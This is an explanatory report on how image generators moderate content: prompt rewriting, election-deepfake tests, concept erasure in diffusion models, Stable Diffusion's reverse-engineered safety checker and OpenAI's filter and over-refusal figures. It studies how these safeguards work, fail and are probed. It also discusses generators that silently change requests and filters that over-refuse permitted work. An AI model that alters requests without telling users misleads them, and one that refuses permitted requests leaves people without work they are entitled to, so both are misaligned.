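Different versions of one product can also apply the same rules differently. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in the Brennan Center's first round of tests, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo and offered one marked as fictional. The slower version would not remove the mark, but the faster version removed it when asked. OpenAI has since fixed this discrepancy.

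### Rewriting the request

When a provider rewrites a prompt, the user still gets a picture, but it is based on the rewritten version. The statue prompt might become "a museum visitor looking at a classical marble figure in a flowing robe".

DALL·E 3 made rewriting a standard step. ChatGPT turned each request into a longer and more detailed prompt, partly because the image model produced better pictures from detailed text. In the same step it replaced the names of public figures with descriptions, described branded objects in generic terms, and added details such as ethnicity to people whom the user had left unspecified. OpenAI published several examples:

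| The user's prompt | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii | A political leader playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | A professional basketball player as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | A well-respected elderly black politician in a Black Panther suit |

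The second picture keeps most of its joke, but the third loses nearly everything because the point was presumably to show Mandela. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what the user wants. An early version of the rewriting added two people to a scene about a kingdom of potatoes.

To measure the effect on public figures, OpenAI took 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce a picture of one and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included an output filter, refused another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures of somebody or something else. Many of these prompts did not explicitly ask for a public figure, so some users were probably satisfied with the result. But if OpenAI had reported only refusals,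 more than a third of the outcomes would have looked like ordinary successes.

OpenAI's programming interface for DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, but developers could not switch the rewriting off.

Most of the evidence about current products comes from the images they produce. OpenAI no longer removes public figures' names from prompts as a general rule, and a model that both interprets the prompt and draws the image can change a request without producing a rewritten prompt that anyone could inspect. OpenAI published before-and-after examples for DALL·E 3 but not for the safe substitutions made by its 2026 "thinking" mode.

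Outside testers have seen image generators both tone down and strengthen what they asked for. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Norden told Hendrix that other tools made the fakes more convincing than the team had requested by adding government seals and real officials. Testers cannot tell from the picture whether a rewritten prompt or the image model itself caused such a change.

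AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a test of earlier generators that used four neutral prompts, in English and German, about German candidates in the 2024 European election. It found that most of the generators included attempts to correct their worst biases, using methods hidden from users.

### Three platforms during the 2024 US election

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) is the most careful measurement of blocking and rewriting over time. The researchers wanted prompts that resembled real political talk instead of scenes invented to trip a filter, so they collected headlines from May to July 2024 from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not. They chose 25 headlines for each of eight politicians, including Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden.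 For three less prominent politicians, they filled the gaps by adapting headlines about their party's presidential candidate.

A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then paraphrased that request, producing 400 prompts in total. The team sent all 400 to three platforms every week from 4 August to 30 November, 18 times. OpenAI's platform ran DALL·E 3, Stability AI's ran its Stable Image Core model, and StarryAI's ran a modified version of an open Stability AI model.

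| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Blocked | 1,227 (17.0%) | 1,063 (14.8%) | 0 |
| Removed politicians' names | yes | no | no |
| Same decision on a prompt and its paraphrase | 80% | 99% | 100% |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked at similar rates overall but in very different patterns. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October. Then, within a week, it went from blocking roughly three of the 400 prompts to blocking more than 250, or about 64%. It blocked 96% of the prompts for people on one of the presidential tickets. The rate fell two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's policy to explain this. The timing strongly suggests a temporary election rule, but users would have had to discover it for themselves.

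A temporary rule like this is easy to defend, since a fake photograph does the most damage when nobody has time to refute it. But the rule was very broad. The prompts included politicians giving speeches and greeting crowds, and since the filter blocked 96% of all prompts, it must have stopped nearly all of these along with the smears. All the prompts asked for photographs, so the study does not show whether the filter would have blocked a cartoon of Trump or Harris.

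OpenAI blocked between 15% and 20% of the prompts in most weeks, but which prompts it blocked varied. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, about 82% got through in more than half of the weeks, and the most common number of blocks was one. When it blocked a prompt or its paraphrase, it blocked both only a quarter of the time. The table shows that both versions got the same decision 80% of the time, but a filter that blocked 17% of prompts at random would produce matching decisions about 72% of the time. Greene and colleagues think the rewriting is the likely cause of the inconsistency, because it changed the text on which later decisions depended.

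OpenAI and Stability AI made the same decision on 74% of the prompts, close to the 73% expected if each had blocked prompts at random at its own rate. Across all platforms and weeks, only three prompts failed every time on the same platform. One, based on a Newsmax headline, showed Harris staging a coup against Biden. Another came from a New York Post report that a Pennsylvania Democrat had accused Governor Josh Shapiro of covering up sexual harassment, though a photograph of this would still have been fabricated.

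OpenAI filtered far more than the 17% of requests it blocked. Every prompt named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting, and most of those kept "Vance" only as somebody's first name. Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, became "a Caucasian male politician". If OpenAI removed the name from 99% of the requests it didn't block, a user who wanted a particular politician failed about 99% of the time. Greene and colleagues checked the text but not the faces in the pictures, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

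The average cosine similarity between the rewritten prompts and the originals never fell below 0.92. By this measure, a request for a speech by Walz is nearly the same as one for a speech by an unnamed politician, although the user probably cared who was speaking.

Greene and colleagues conclude that removing names from prompts limited DALL·E 3's usefulness for political deepfakes more than blocking prompts did. StarryAI, which did neither, generated all 7,200 requested images.

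### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

Two years later, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures of 15 public figures at a protest and found that they still differed widely in what they allowed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too* (2025).

In the spring of 2026 the Brennan Center tested six image generators on common falsehoods about US elections, and all six produced fakes. The pictures included a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The center repeated the tests in October, weeks before the midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. EconoTimes'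 *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the remaining three had changed little.

Only Google and Meta got worse. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make one in April.

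ChatGPT now answered the prompts about election fraud with cartoons, a substitution the user can see at a glance. A cartoon also restricts users less than a refusal does. A newspaper can still illustrate an article about ballot stuffing with a drawing, and few people will mistake the drawing for evidence.

A second test makes OpenAI's improvement look narrower. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results can be correct, because a provider can restrict one kind of election content but not another. The Brennan Center's examples concern ballots and official documents, while NewsGuard tested claims about candidates, and OpenAI has allowed pictures of public figures since 2025.

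The Brennan tests measured what generators will draw when asked, so they do not show how many voters saw or believed such pictures. They do suggest that viewers can't rely on chatbots to identify fakes, because most of the chatbots failed to recognise the pictures as AI-generated, even when they had made them themselves.

### Refusing openly or changing the request silently

A refusal leaves the user without a picture, but it makes clear that the filter blocked the request, even when the notice is vague or gives the wrong reason. The author who wanted a picture of the museum visitor can then complain, try another product or hire an illustrator. Researchers can also count refusals.

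Rewriting a prompt usually preserves more of the request than blocking it does. Someone who wanted a funny picture of an athlete on a racehorse may not mind that it isn't LeBron James, and will prefer it to an error message. When a filter is overcautious, rewriting can also produce an acceptable version of a request that would otherwise be rejected. But users who aren't told about the change may draw false conclusions from the image. In 2024, a teacher in another country who didn't know what Tim Walz looked like could have asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of him and, because of a filter meant to prevent political fakes, shown a class a man who does not exist.

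Explaining every change to a request would help abusers find the limits, so providers have a reason to keep quiet. But refusals, which providers issue all the time, reveal much of the same information. The slower version of ChatGPT showed an alternative in the spring tests. It told the user what it would not make, described the marked memo it could make instead, and asked whether that was acceptable.

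A substitution can be unsafe even when the provider discloses it. Ahmed argues that Runway's version of the ballot scene was a weak barrier because anyone could reverse the change, and that an outright refusal is sometimes better. That seems right when the altered picture would still serve most of the fake's purpose, such as an edited photograph of a real woman in slightly more clothing than the user asked for. Such cases are a small part of what people request. For the nude statue, the provider could draw the robe and add a sentence telling the user about the change.

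## Steering the model away from forbidden content

Prompt filters miss many forbidden pictures because innocent words can produce them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts by real Stable Diffusion users, choosing ones whose pictures resembled keywords for sex, violence and similar subjects. Software rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet the model drew something inappropriate 39% of the time. In a separate test, the prompt "japanese body" produced explicit nudity in more than 75% of pictures, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. A provider can prevent such results by changing how the model draws, either at each step of making a picture or permanently in its weights.

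### Classifier-free guidance

Most of these methods build on classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without a description, by leaving out the description at random during training. At each drawing step, the finished model makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

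guided prediction = ε̂(x) + g × [ε̂(x, p) − ε̂(x)]

Here x is the unfinished picture and p is the prompt. ε̂(x) is the noise that the model predicts without the prompt, and ε̂(x, p) is the noise it predicts with the prompt. The guidance scale, g, multiplies the difference in brackets, which is what the prompt contributes. If the model predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1.

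Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but makes them less varied, so an image generator loses some variety even if its provider forbids nothing. Negative prompting uses the same formula but replaces the unconditional prediction, ε̂(x), with the prediction for the unwanted text.

### Subtracting an "unsafe" direction

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, for a text that describes what the picture should not contain. Leaving out a term that carries over corrections from earlier steps, the formula is

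guided prediction = ε̂(x) + g × [ε̂(x, p) − ε̂(x) − γ], with γ = μ × [ε̂(x, u) − ε̂(x)]

The unsafe text is u, and γ is the push it would give the picture. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every number in the grid. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe text's by a set threshold. This is meant to leave harmless parts of the picture alone. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.6 in the example above and μ is 1, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1 instead of 1.1.

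The default unsafe text is a list of 20 terms, including "nudity", "blood", "suffering" and "weapons", which the team based on the policies of products such as DALL·E. A painting of a crucifixion involves at least three of them. A provider can change the list without retraining the model, and can choose how strongly to apply it:

| Setting | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | Typical effect on nudity |
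|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | – |
| Weak | 29% | may leave nudes in oil paintings |
| Medium | 19% | adds a bikini, for example |
| Strong | 13% | adds more clothing, such as a dress |
| Maximum | 9% | adds still more clothing |

At the maximum setting, the software still flagged 9% of pictures, but it wrongly flags harmless pictures at about the same rate, so most of those were probably harmless. The strong setting also reduced the share of explicit pictures for "japanese body" to 12%, close to the average for all countries, which benefits people whom the training data had sexualised.

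Steering seems to reduce image quality only slightly. In a user study, participants rated the safer picture at least as good as the original in about 63% of judgements. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that people slightly preferred the safer pictures, but the 63% includes ties, so it does not establish a preference.

### Writing the change into the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the extra term from the software. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore changed the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of a concept and no new pictures. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target, and a second copy trains until its predictions match:

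new ε̂(x, c) ← ε̂(x) − η × [ε̂(x, c) − ε̂(x)]

Here c is the concept, η is the strength of the erasure, and both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy. The formula resembles guidance with a minus sign instead of a plus. If the original model predicts 0.2 without the word "nudity" and 0.5 with it, then at a strength of 1 the new model learns to predict −0.1 with the word, so a request for nudity pushes the picture away from nudity.

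The effect depends on which weights are retrained. Retraining only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for removing an artist's style. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, they retrain the other layers instead. When they used this second method to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

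Erasure reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 across the 4,703 prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced 417, although its developers had filtered nudity out of the training data and spent 150,000 hours of processor time on training. Erasure took 1,000 short training steps. Developers who want to release an open model that does not readily produce pornography therefore have a strong reason to choose erasure over a data filter that also discards pictures of clothed people.

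But stronger erasure soon damages pictures of other subjects while removing only a little more nudity. At a strength of 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising ten kinds of ordinary object, such as golf balls and parachutes, by 7%. At a strength of 10, it removed 92% of the nudity and reduced accuracy by 34%.

### Newer methods

Many later methods reuse the training target of Erased Stable Diffusion, but another family skips the gradual training. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes how one of these methods, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculates new cross-attention weights directly so that the forbidden words lead to a replacement concept. For the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports the best results from replacing "nude woman" with "woman with clothes", so a user who asks for the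 first is meant to get the second without being told.

Preference training teaches the model from pairs of pictures instead of a concept's name. For each prompt, the developer supplies a safe picture and an unsafe one, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(safe) − Δ(unsafe)])

Each Δ measures how much more likely the new model is than a frozen copy to draw that picture. σ is the function that turns a sum into a probability, as in the text classifier described earlier, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe picture. Direct unlearning optimization, which *Mosaic* (2026) cites among earlier work, is a method of this type. Its advantage is that a pair can show exactly what should change, for example the same woman on the same beach with and without clothes. But whoever chooses the pairs also decides what counts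 as safe. If every bare breast in the data is on the unsafe side, the model has no reason to treat a nursing mother differently. (Developers also use preference training to make pictures more attractive, which can narrow their style.)

Many newer models draw a picture in one to four steps because their developers trained them to imitate a slower "teacher" model. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested such models on 1,000 explicit prompts. A nudity detector flagged 24% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32% of those from Turbo, its fast version. After erasure with the 2023 method, the figures fell to 8% and 15%.

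Ziv and Sharif found two likely reasons why erasure works less well on fast models. In most fast models, small changes to the weights alter predictions much more than they do in a slow model. Training has also built guidance into the fast model's ordinary predictions, which distorts the difference between its predictions with and without the word "nudity". In Turbo, the cosine similarity between this difference and the teacher's was only 0.30.

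Their own method, DICE, trains at all noise levels equally and penalises any drift from the fast model's earlier predictions. It reduced the share of Turbo's pictures that were flagged to 3%, while a score for how much people would like its harmless pictures hardly changed (from 0.287 to 0.283 with four drawing steps). But a second detector flagged 43%, down from 66%. DICE clearly helps, but the detectors disagree too much to tell from these figures how much nudity remains.

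### Rules for particular subjects in particular contexts

Erasing a concept everywhere to prevent one misuse also blocks its harmless uses. *Moderator*, a system for Stable Diffusion models, instead lets an administrator write rules that combine an object, an action and a style. One example rule forbids pictures of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but allows other pictures of him. The administrator also chooses whether to remove the content, replace it or cover it with a mosaic, and records a reason. A rule against fake pictures of Donald Trump fighting with police could replace the fight with Trump standing beside them. The picture would still be fabricated, as the system's designers concede, but it would do less harm.

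To enforce a rule, the system generates pictures of the forbidden scene, trains a copy of the model on them and records how the weights change. Subtracting this change makes the original model worse at drawing the scene. Because that would also damage harmless pictures of Hanks and of McDonald's advertisements, the system adds something back:

new weights = θ + s × (τ_A + τ_B − τ_AB)

The original weights are θ, and s sets the strength. τ_AB is the change learned from Hanks advertising McDonald's, τ_A is the change from Hanks alone, and τ_B is the change from the advertisements alone.

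Fourteen volunteers acting as administrators needed an average of 2.29 attempts to write a rule that passed 20 test prompts. In a second experiment, 32 users tried to obtain pictures that the rules blocked, and 65% did not succeed within 15 attempts. However, rules that passed the tests could still be imprecise. One volunteer wrote a rule that replaced Einstein with a bear, and it passed every test, but the volunteer later found that the model drew other people as bears too. The quality of unrelated pictures also declined as the number of rules rose from 6 to 20, which is a problem for any provider with a long usage policy.

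The designers first tried rules with exceptions ("moderate this unless that"), but dropped them because rules that allow content easily conflict with rules that forbid it. An administrator therefore can't write "no nudity except breastfeeding" and has to list the forbidden situations instead. That takes more work than a universal ban, but it makes the administrator specify the harm. A censor could use the same precision to remove protesters from a scene and leave everything else intact. The designers' own list of moderation needs includes "national unity and sovereignty". They acknowledge the risk of censorship and describe the recorded reason as only a first step towards preventing it.

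### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Two studies from 2025 measured what else a model loses when a developer erases a concept. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red metallic chair". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt. For subjects the model was supposed to keep, its pictures were correct about 92% of the time before erasure and 53% to 68% of the time afterwards, depending on the erasure method and the software that checked the pictures.

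Erasing a concept did the most damage to the concepts closest to it. For example, no method could erase "blue couch" and leave the model able to produce a blue chair. Features of an erased object also moved to other things in the picture, so that a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Such transfers occurred in about 36% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 62% of pictures after erasure. Erased content can also sometimes be recovered, so a developer may get these side effects without full protection.

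Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose more than 100 concepts with close relatives and tested five methods, generating ten pictures for each prompt. CLIP then checked whether the pictures showed the relatives that should have survived:

| Subjects that should survive | Original model | Least damaging method | Most damaging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects (a tiger after erasing "cat") | 85.0% | 82.7% | 64.3% |
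| Artists with a similar style (Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh) | 69.0% | 61.0% | 22.8% |
| The other half of a pair (the moon after erasing "sun") | 88.5% | 86.1% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage in all three rows, but the erased object still appeared in 41.8% of its pictures, compared with 8.1% for the most thorough method. Amara and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by listing tigers and panthers as subjects to preserve while they erased cats. Pictures of the big cats improved, but some distortions remained, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew.

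Even when the right subject appeared, it often had misplaced body parts or was less sharp. Eleven people from the team's institution each compared 50 pairs of pictures and generally preferred those from the original model. The panel was small, but its judgements agree with the automated scores.

Both studies used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and newer models may separate similar subjects better. The small loss of quality with DICE is encouraging, but a general quality score can't rule out damage to subjects similar to the forbidden one, since a model could still score well on landscapes and portraits after losing the ability to draw tigers.

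### What happens to harmless nudity

Removing pornography from a model may also damage its ability to depict similar subjects, such as breastfeeding, medical illustration and the nudes of European painting. The usual tests are badly suited to detecting this damage. Developers commonly check a model's quality after erasure with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that, as Gandikota and colleagues note, contains no nudity, so a model that could no longer produce any classical nudes could still score very well. More broadly, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks emphasise how thoroughly a method erases its target and barely assess whether similar but distinct subjects survive.

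Some tests reward the removal of harmless content. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) counts exposed body regions in generated pictures. The original model's pictures contained 1,234, including 391 female breasts and 330 armpits. An erasure method can therefore improve its score by showing fewer armpits. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), the automated judge marks a white statue of a nude woman as a policy violation, so a method would get credit for covering the statue.

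*VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, the detector behind many of these figures, flagged 36 of 118 cases in which a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy. Armour, puppets, male torsos and fully covered people could trigger it. Reports may therefore overstate how often erasure fails, and a developer who keeps strengthening the erasure until NudeNet flags nothing will remove far more than nudity.

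*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) checked features that erasure was supposed to spare and found direct evidence that it can damage a model's ability to depict the human body. The worst method, SalUn, uses unsafe pictures to learn what to remove, and it came to associate the whole human body with nudity. Methods that changed only how the model represents the word for the erased concept avoided this side effect, so developers can prevent some of the damage, at least if they test for it.

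### Why users rarely notice

Unlike a refusal or a blurred picture, steering leaves no visible sign, and it doesn't change the user's prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion can leave the first steps of image generation untouched to preserve the composition. A user who asks for a nursing mother on a bench may get the right setting, light and pose, but with a bikini top that looks like part of the model's ordinary output.

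Erasing a concept from a model's weights is even harder to recognise, because the side effects look like ordinary errors. Someone who gets a deformed tiger will probably blame the model or reword the prompt, and has no reason to suspect that a developer erased cats. Researchers detect the damage by comparing images that the original and edited models generate from the same random noise, which users of a closed product can't do.

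Schramowski and colleagues urged everyone who uses their method to state which content it suppresses. For models that have had concepts erased, a useful statement would also include how accurately the model draws related subjects before and after the edit. A midwife choosing a tool to illustrate a leaflet could then see that a safety measure makes it draw breastfeeding badly, and pick another one.

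## Checking the finished picture

An output filter can catch a forbidden picture that came from an innocent prompt. It can also allow a suspicious prompt's harmless result, such as a marble statue, provided no earlier check has refused the request. However, the provider has to pay to generate pictures that the filter then blocks.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion came with a very simple output filter in 2022, the safety checker. It blacks out any picture that CLIP places too close to one of a few stored concepts. The public code, in a copy on Hugging Face, has room for 17 concept vectors (lists of numbers that CLIP produced from words) and for three more that it calls "special care" vectors. The developers did not document how the checker uses them, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code:

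1. CLIP converts the finished picture into a vector.
2. The checker compares this vector with the three special care vectors. If the picture is close to any of them, the checker becomes stricter in the next step.
3. It compares the picture with each of the 17 concept vectors.
4. If any similarity is above the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black picture.

In symbols, the checker blocks a picture v if, for any concept i,

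cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

Here cᵢ is the concept's vector, tᵢ is its threshold and a is an adjustment that is normally zero. Suppose the threshold for "nude" is 0.20 and a picture of a nursing mother scores 0.19. With no adjustment, it passes. But all three special care concepts describe children. If the baby brings the picture close enough to one of them, a rises to, say, 0.02, and the result is 0.19 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.01, so the checker blocks the picture. It makes sense to be stricter when a child appears, because sexual images of children are the worst thing such a model could draw, but the stricter check can also block pictures of breastfeeding, which nearly always show a breast and a baby together.

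The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users explicit language and content. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of likely words through CLIP and found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity. A list that a developer posted on a Hugging Face forum, in *Custom Safety checker class*, also has 17 entries. They include "nude", "18+" and "uncensored", and four refer to breasts or nipples. The checker does not check for violence or gore, even when the victim is a child.

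Rando and colleagues also found a strange false positive. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw", probably because of the text that accompanied them on the web. A satirist would have seen only a black square in place of each blocked picture and could not have guessed the reason.

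Boykis (2022) points out in a blog post about the code that a person has to choose how strict the checker is and that, according to a comment beside the setting, a stronger filter will also block more benign images. Users who run the model themselves can delete the checker, so it mainly protects people who don't want to see explicit pictures by accident. Rando and colleagues object more to its secrecy than to its mistakes. They warn that somebody could use hidden concepts for censorship, and a vector for "protest march" would look like any other list of numbers.

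### OpenAI's layers of checks

OpenAI gives the decision to a reasoning model, which works through a written policy before it answers. According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card, a language model first checks the request. The reasoning model then checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator together, to detect malicious edits. For example, a beach photograph and the words "make the clothes smaller" are harmless separately, but harmful together if the photograph shows a colleague. After generation, the reasoning model checks the finished picture. If the request or a picture fails any check, the user gets no picture.

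Unlike a similarity score, a reasoning model can in principle apply an exemption for breastfeeding. It can also report why it blocked something. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for a blocked picture, which gives the stage at which the request failed ("output") and the category ("sexual"). ChatGPT users have complained of generic notices, so OpenAI could apparently tell them more than it does. The same user reports that many requests blocked in the developer interface succeed in ChatGPT, though this is one person's account.

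OpenAI's April 2026 system card shows how much the check on the picture adds to the check on the prompt. The company ran adversarial prompts through ChatGPT Images 2.0 and had a separate model grade the results, taking the consensus of ten judgements. The overlap between the two checks follows from the published totals:

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
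| Both checks caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the picture check caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

In ordinary mode, the picture check on its own caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 77.2%. In thinking mode, the prompt check caught fewer than half. Thinking mode turns many adversarial requests into safe pictures, so the forbidden pictures that remain probably come from subtler prompts.

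The two checks also make largely different mistakes. If their errors were independent, 2.9% of the forbidden pictures would get past both in ordinary mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9% and 12.5%, which is a strong argument for checking twice. But if the checks also make different mistakes on harmless pictures, using both produces more false positives than using the first alone.

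All these figures depend on the grading model. If it and the filter both fail to detect certain kinds of forbidden picture, those pictures will not be counted in either the 685 or the misses.

### The September 2026 results

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts that it had written to elicit forbidden pictures. These are the results for Sunburst, one of the product's two models:

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
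|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Remaining categories | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

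OpenAI deals with sexual prompts almost entirely by blocking them. In every other category, at least seven in ten prompts still produced a safe picture. Some of these prompts may have failed to draw anything forbidden out of the model, and the model may have toned others down, but the results do not distinguish between the two.

The unsafe share was lower than the 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some categories were small. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each, but the percentages for extremism are consistent with only 39 prompts. With no unsafe pictures in 39 attempts, the true rate could still be about 7%.

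OpenAI's own policy defines what counts as unsafe. By that standard, only 0.35% of the political prompts led to an unsafe picture. But OpenAI may have no rule against much of what NewsGuard counted as election falsehoods in its test, where the results were far less favourable.

The harm from a filter's misses depends on what the model draws when nothing stops it. *A Safety Report*, an independent test of several models, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to tone requests down without telling the user, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking. On a benchmark of harmful prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's, and the pictures that got past Seedream's filters were often extreme. A provider that relies on an output filter alone therefore needs a very good one. Toning requests down reduces this risk but reintroduces the problem of silent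 substitution.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so the September figures describe an earlier version.

### The missing over-refusal figure

In March 2025 OpenAI measured both kinds of error and found that letting the chat model refuse requests made the system slightly safer but much more likely to refuse permitted requests. On the red teamers' prompts, most of the increase in over-refusal involved violent, abusive or hateful imagery. The over-refusal score for that category fell from 0.917 to 0.795, which means the system refused about one permitted request in five. For erotic content, the score fell only from 0.912 to 0.884.

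A novelist illustrating a battle, which the policy allowed, would have wanted to know that.

Neither the April nor the September 2026 card gives an over-refusal score. In the April test, the grader found 2,427 of 3,112 pictures acceptable. OpenAI added the 658 forbidden pictures that its filters caught and reported that 99.1% of the outputs were safe. By this measure, an acceptable picture counts as a success even if a filter withholds it. OpenAI could have at least reported a false positive rate for adversarial prompts by counting how many of the 2,427 its filters would have blocked.

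The September categories have the same gap. OpenAI labels every blocked prompt "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but when a check blocks a request before the model draws anything, no one can know what the picture would have looked like. Some of the 89.1% of sexual prompts that were blocked might have produced a harmless nude in the style of an old painting.

Without an over-refusal figure, readers can't tell whether a new version is more accurate or only stricter. The share of blocked prompts fell slightly between Images 2.0 and Sunburst, from 23.1% to 21.9%, so the filters do not seem to have become stricter with adversarial requests. But these figures don't measure how often the filters refuse harmless requests, such as a midwife asking for a picture of a nursing mother. Outsiders can estimate that only by sending a product harmless prompts and counting the refusals.

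### Why most blocked pictures may be harmless

Suppose an image generator receives a million requests, and 10,000 of them (1%) break the rules. Its filter catches 95% of these (9,500) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000 (49,500). It therefore blocks 59,000 requests, about 84% of which are harmless.

The general formula is

harmless share of blocks = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + rπ]

where π is the share of requests that break the rules, r is the filter's recall and f is its false positive rate. With recall fixed at 95%, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

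| Requests that break the rules | False positive rate | Forbidden requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 34% |
| 22% | 5% | 209,000 | 39,000 | 16% |

The last row uses the share of forbidden pictures in OpenAI's April test. About 84% of the filter's blocks would be correct in such a test, but only about 16% would be correct in ordinary use. A company that measures precision only on adversarial prompts will therefore badly overestimate the filter's precision in ordinary use.

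OpenAI's real false positive rate is probably well below 5%. Its 2025 over-refusal score on prompts that resembled real use was 0.993, which suggests a rate of about 0.7% if the company counted only permitted requests. At that rate, if 1% of requests broke the rules and the filter caught 95% of those, about 42% of blocked requests would be harmless. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and 0.7% of that is 28 million. The rate in ordinary use may be lower still, because OpenAI chose the test prompts to cover its safety categories and most people's requests aren't close to breaking a rule.

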